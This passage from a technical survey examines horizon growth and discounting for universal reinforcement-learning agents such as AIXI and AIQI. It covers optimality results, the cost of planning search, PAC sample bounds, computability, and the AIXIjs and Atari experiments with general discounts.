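AIQI also shows why learning the value of a policy is not always enough. Kim and Lee describe a task with short episodes in which one opening move leads to a reward of 1 if the agent makes every later move correctly. Other openings guarantee a small reward. Suppose another policy has controlled the agent and has nearly always failed after the opening that can earn 1. AIQI correctly learns that this opening has been worth less than the others under that policy. When AIQI takes over, it therefore prefers the small reward, although it could have earned 1 by playing the rest of the episode well.

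The Bayesian agent in ergodic Markov decision processes, from Hutter's 2002 theorem, is the only entry in the table whose horizon must grow without limit.

| Result | Type of optimality | Environment class | Permitted horizon growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian agent (Hutter) | self-optimizing | countable classes of ergodic Markov decision processes | must grow without limit, at any rate |
| Any deterministic policy (Lattimore, reported by Leike) | weak | all computable environments | impossible unless sublinear |
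| BayesExp (Lattimore, reported by Leike) | weak | any countable class | sublinear and never shrinking |
| Thompson sampling (Leike) | in mean | any countable class | any |
| Regret of policies that are optimal in mean (Leike) | regret grows more slowly than m | recoverable environments | sublinear; the modified proof also covers power discounts |
| Inq (Cohen and colleagues) | strong | all computable environments | bounded |
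| AIQI (Kim and Lee) | strong, up to a tolerance ε | any class that meets the grain of truth condition | bounded, with weights that eventually shrink at least geometrically |

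## What does a growing horizon cost in computation, and what have simulations shown?

The optimality results in the last section assume that an agent can find the best plan over any horizon, and they ignore the computation this takes. A real program has to search for that plan, and searching further ahead usually takes longer.

### Searching through possible futures

At every step the agent chooses one of A actions, and the environment returns one of E percepts (combinations of an observation and a reward). A search that examines every possibility h steps ahead therefore covers

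(A · E)^h

futures. With two actions and two percepts, this is about a million futures at a depth of 10 steps and 10^12 at a depth of 20.

If each step multiplies the possible futures by four, a geometric agent with γ = 0.95, whose half-weight horizon is 14 steps, would have to search 4^14, or about 270 million, futures at every age. Under the quadratic discount, the half-weight horizon equals the agent's age, so the number of futures quadruples with each step of life, from about a million at age 10 to about 10^60 at age 100. With the discount e^(-√k)/√k, the agent has to search about 270 million futures at age 100 and more than 10^83 at age 10,000. The number of futures stays polynomial in the age k only if the horizon h grows no faster than a multiple of log k. For example, if h = log₂ k, then 4^h = k².

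Exhaustive search is also infeasible for most geometric agents. At ε = 0.05, the agent with γ = 0.95 has to look 59 steps ahead, which means searching about 3 × 10^35 futures.

Aslanides explains that a universal agent can't save computation by storing its results, because the general model assigns values to whole histories and no history occurs twice. The agent therefore has to plan afresh at every step. This repeated planning was the main computational bottleneck in AIXIjs, the browser software Aslanides wrote.

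AIXIjs uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates a limited number of futures and concentrates on those that look promising. For a fixed number of simulations, the computation per decision grows only in proportion to the search depth, but the simulations cover a rapidly shrinking share of the possible futures as the depth increases. If nothing along the way points to a reward, random simulation, like random exploration, is unlikely to find it. With two actions available at each step, it finds a particular sequence of 100 steps about once in 10^30 attempts.

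### The age-dependent Bellman equation

Planning is much cheaper in a known, finite Markov decision process, because the value of a state does not depend on how the agent got there. Let R(s, a) be the expected reward for taking action a in state s, and P(s'|s, a) the probability that state s' comes next. The best achievable value at age k is then

V\*_k(s) = max_a [ (γ_k/Γ_k) · R(s, a) + (Γ_(k+1)/Γ_k) · Σ_s' P(s'|s, a) · V\*_(k+1)(s') ]

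This is the Bellman equation for a general discount. Leike and Hutter (2017) use the same recursion in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI*, with histories in place of states.

Under geometric discounting, the two factors are 1 − γ and γ at every age. V\*_k is then the same function at every age, and one policy is optimal for the agent's whole life. Value iteration, a standard method, computes this function by starting from a guess and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so with γ = 0.95, about 45 passes are enough to cut the error to a tenth of its initial size.

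Under the quadratic discount, the factors are 1/(k+1) and k/(k+1). The values at age k depend on those at age k + 1, and so on without end. The best action in a state may also change with age. For example, the quadratic agent switches its choice at step 11 in Naik and colleagues' test, which offers a small early reward or a larger late one.

The agent can still guess the values at some late step and work backwards. After h steps back to age k, the error is at most k/(k+h), the share of the remaining weight that lies after that late step. One sweep back from step 20,000 gives the values for every age up to 1,000 with an error of at most 0.05. That is 20 passes per step of life, so a linear horizon is practical in a small process that the agent already knows. However, the agent has to store a table of actions for each age, and if it is still learning, it has to repeat the sweep as its estimates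 of P and R change.

### How much experience does a longer horizon require?

A longer horizon also affects how much data an agent needs. Lattimore and Hutter (2012), in *PAC Bounds for Discounted MDPs*, studied the number of steps at which a learning agent's policy is more than ε worse than optimal. For a process with S states and A actions under geometric discounting, their upper and lower bounds both grow like

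S · A / (ε² · (1 − γ)³)

apart from logarithmic factors. The upper bound assumes that each action leads to at most two possible next states. Raising γ from 0.95 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 125.

Much of this cubic growth arises because value in the bound is an unnormalized discounted sum. That sum can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so a fixed ε becomes a stricter standard as γ rises. If values are normalized to lie between 0 and 1, ε is replaced by ε/(1 − γ) and the bound becomes S · A / (ε² · (1 − γ)), which grows only in proportion to the quasi-horizon. This linear growth makes sense if each trial of an uncertain action takes about one horizon to show its result and the number of trials needed stays fixed.

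A similar conversion applies to learning in episodes of H steps. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (2017) proves that an algorithm may need on the order of S · A · H³/ε² episodes when the transition probabilities can differ at every step. Two of the three factors of H again come from measuring value as a total, and the third comes from having to learn H separate sets of probabilities. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate as the best possible, and reports powers of H from four to six for some models with more structure.

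In a simpler setting, *Settling the Horizon-Dependence of Sample Complexity in Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and Yang, 2021) later showed that, for a fixed number of states and actions, the number of episodes needed for a given accuracy need not grow with the horizon H. Each episode still lasts H steps, so the total experience needed grows in proportion to H.

These theorems cover fixed horizons, but they suggest why learning is hard with a linear horizon. For 10 states, two actions and ε = 0.1, the normalized bound is about 2,000 times the horizon, ignoring constants and logarithms. A quadratic agent's horizon is about equal to its age, so the bound always exceeds its age and guarantees nothing. Under the discount e^(-√k)/√k, whose quasi-horizon is 2√k, the bound falls below the agent's age after 16 million steps.

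The bounds are consistent with Hutter's theorem on ergodic Markov decision processes. They describe the worst process for each γ, which gets slower to learn as γ rises, while the theorem is about a fixed process with a growing horizon.

### Can a computer approximate AIXI with an infinite horizon?

Leike and Hutter (2017) study what a computer could do with unlimited running time. They call a policy limit computable if a program can keep revising its choice of action for each history and eventually settle on the right one, even if the program can't detect when it has settled.

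A version of AIXI whose value is always within ε of optimal is provably limit computable, even with an infinite horizon. Exact AIXI is harder to compute because of ties. If two actions are both worth exactly 0.5, their estimated values may approach 0.5 while the action with the higher estimate keeps changing, so the program never settles on one. A program that tolerates an error of ε can keep its current choice until another action looks clearly better, so it eventually stops switching.

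The paper's abstract states that exact AIXI is not limit computable, but the proof concerns optimal policies in a specially constructed environment. For AIXI itself, under the definition of value used here, the paper proves only weaker results, such as that no program computes it exactly.

With a growing horizon, the tolerance must also shrink over time. Suppose pressing a button once brings a reward of 0.8 at that step and every later one. Under the quadratic discount, waiting one more step at age k loses 0.8/(k+1), which is less than 0.01 from age 80 onwards. An agent that always tolerated a loss of 0.01 could wait forever and receive no reward. The published proof uses the same tolerance at every step and does not account for this. Halving the tolerance at each step fixes the proof, because the losses then add up to at most ε.

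The theorem holds however fast the horizon grows, as long as the discount is summable and a computer can approximate its weights from below. Hutter's universal discount meets both conditions, so ε-optimal AIXI with that discount is limit computable.

Leike and Hutter prove a stronger result for known computable environments. If the discount is computable, a program can compute an ε-optimal policy and then halt. The proof cuts the plan off at the effective horizon, so the program must be able to calculate that horizon. The result doesn't cover the universal discount, because neither its weights nor its horizon is computable.

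An infinite horizon made AIXI harder to approximate under Hutter's older definition of value (2005), which counts only rewards in futures that never end. AIXI's mixture includes programs that at some point stop producing percepts. An agent using this definition would prefer a reward of 0.01 followed by zeros forever to a reward of 1 after which the environment stops. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, showed that under this definition even ε-optimal AIXI with an infinite lifetime is not limit computable for some choices of programming language, although it is limit computable with a finite lifetime. The recursive definition of value counts every reward and removes this difference.

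The 2017 paper also constructs a limit-computable version of BayesExp that is still weakly optimal. Its exploration thresholds must be computable and must also meet the original agent's condition, so a linear horizon is again too long.

### The AIXIjs experiments

In 2017 Lamont and colleagues added general discount functions to AIXIjs and tested them in a small, deterministic environment. One action gives an immediate reward of 4 and returns the agent to the start. The other gives nothing until the agent has chosen it six times in a row, and then gives 1,000. Over 200 steps, an agent that always pursues the large reward collects 33,000 in total, while one that always takes the small reward collects 792.

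The agent knew the environment and planned by Monte Carlo tree search. For geometric and hyperbolic discounting, the team used a search depth of 10 and 10,000 simulations per decision. For power discounting, with weights k^(-1.01), they used a depth of 7 and 100,000 simulations.

The geometric agent took the small reward for γ up to 0.4 and worked towards the large one for γ of 0.6 or more. At γ = 0.5 it alternated erratically between them, probably because of errors in the search. The power agent took the small reward for about 100 steps. It then collected the large reward occasionally, then more and more often, and finally pursued only the large one, earning a total reward of 15,412.

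Lamont and colleagues conclude that the agent was at first too short-sighted to wait and became more patient as its horizon grew. The stated discount does not support this explanation. At step 1, the large reward is worth 164, because it arrives at step 6, where its weight is 0.164, while taking the small reward at all seven steps within the search depth is worth about 10. By the formula in the second section, the half-weight horizon of this discount is already about 10^30 steps at age 1. For the optimal policy to switch at around step 100, the exponent would have to be around 100 instead of 1.01.

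The late switch may come from the planner, which gives a bonus to actions it has rarely simulated. This bonus stays the same size as the agent ages, while the discount weights shrink. The bonus therefore matters more at later ages and makes the search broader. The experiments do not test this.

The hyperbolic results have a similar problem. According to the conference version by Lamont and colleagues, the agent was far-sighted when the impatience parameter κ was below 1.8 and short-sighted otherwise (the longer paper accidentally reverses this). At 1.8 it procrastinated, taking the reward of 4 at every step while planning to start on the large reward at the next step. But with the stated weights of 1/(1 + κd) for a delay of d steps, postponing the start by one step loses about 15 and gains 4, so the agent should have started at once.

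Testing in a known environment separates the effect of the discount from that of the agent's beliefs, and a tiny environment allows exact calculation. But a test in a known environment can't show whether a growing horizon helps an agent explore. The search depth also stayed at seven steps throughout, so the experiment did not measure how much computation planning over a growing horizon would require.

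### Learning with general discounts

Later work applied general discounts to agents that learn with neural networks. In 2019, *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* used the fact that a hyperbolic discount is a mixture of geometric ones, much as the quadratic discount was in Hutter's argument about survival. The agent learns a separate value for each of several γ and adds these values with fixed weights. Using the same weights at every step amounts to a sliding discount, so the agent may abandon its earlier plans.

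In 2022 Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl developed a theory for arbitrary discounts in continuous time, in which the value depends explicitly on time. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, use a discrete version, which is the age-dependent Bellman equation above apart from the normalization. To approximate it, their agent also learns values for several γ but changes the weights over time. If γ_i starts with weight w_i, then after t steps its weight is

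w_i · γ_i^t / Σ_j w_j · γ_j^t

As in the survival argument, these weights follow Bayes' rule and shift towards the larger γ, so the agent becomes more patient over time.

Moghimi and colleagues tested the method on 50 Atari games with a hyperbolic discount, ten values of γ and three training runs per game. The table compares its average score with those of four other agents.

| Compared with | Games in which the new agent scored higher | Median improvement |
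|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 39 of 50 | 18% |
| Fixed weights, with the time step as an input | 33 of 50 | 8% |
| Ten values of γ, acting on the largest alone | 36 of 50 | 17% |
| A single γ = 0.99 | 40 of 50 | 51% |

The second row is the fairest test of the changing weights, because both agents receive the time step. The two agents in the last rows do not receive it, which may explain part of their disadvantage. Learning ten values at once also helps by itself. The agent that learned all ten but acted only on the largest γ beat the agent with a single γ in 30 games. Learning ten values increased running time by less than 5% compared with a single γ.

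These agents have bounded horizons, unlike those in the theory. The step count restarts with every game, and since no γ exceeds 0.999, the half-weight horizon is at most 693 steps. For tasks without an end, Moghimi and colleagues cap the ratio γ_(k+1)/γ_k below 1, because otherwise the Bellman equation would not shrink errors at a fixed rate. Capping the quadratic discount at its ratio for step 1,000 would keep the horizon at 347 steps from then on.

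The tests also left out especially hard games, including Montezuma's Revenge and Pitfall, where rewards are rare and an agent has to plan far ahead to reach them.
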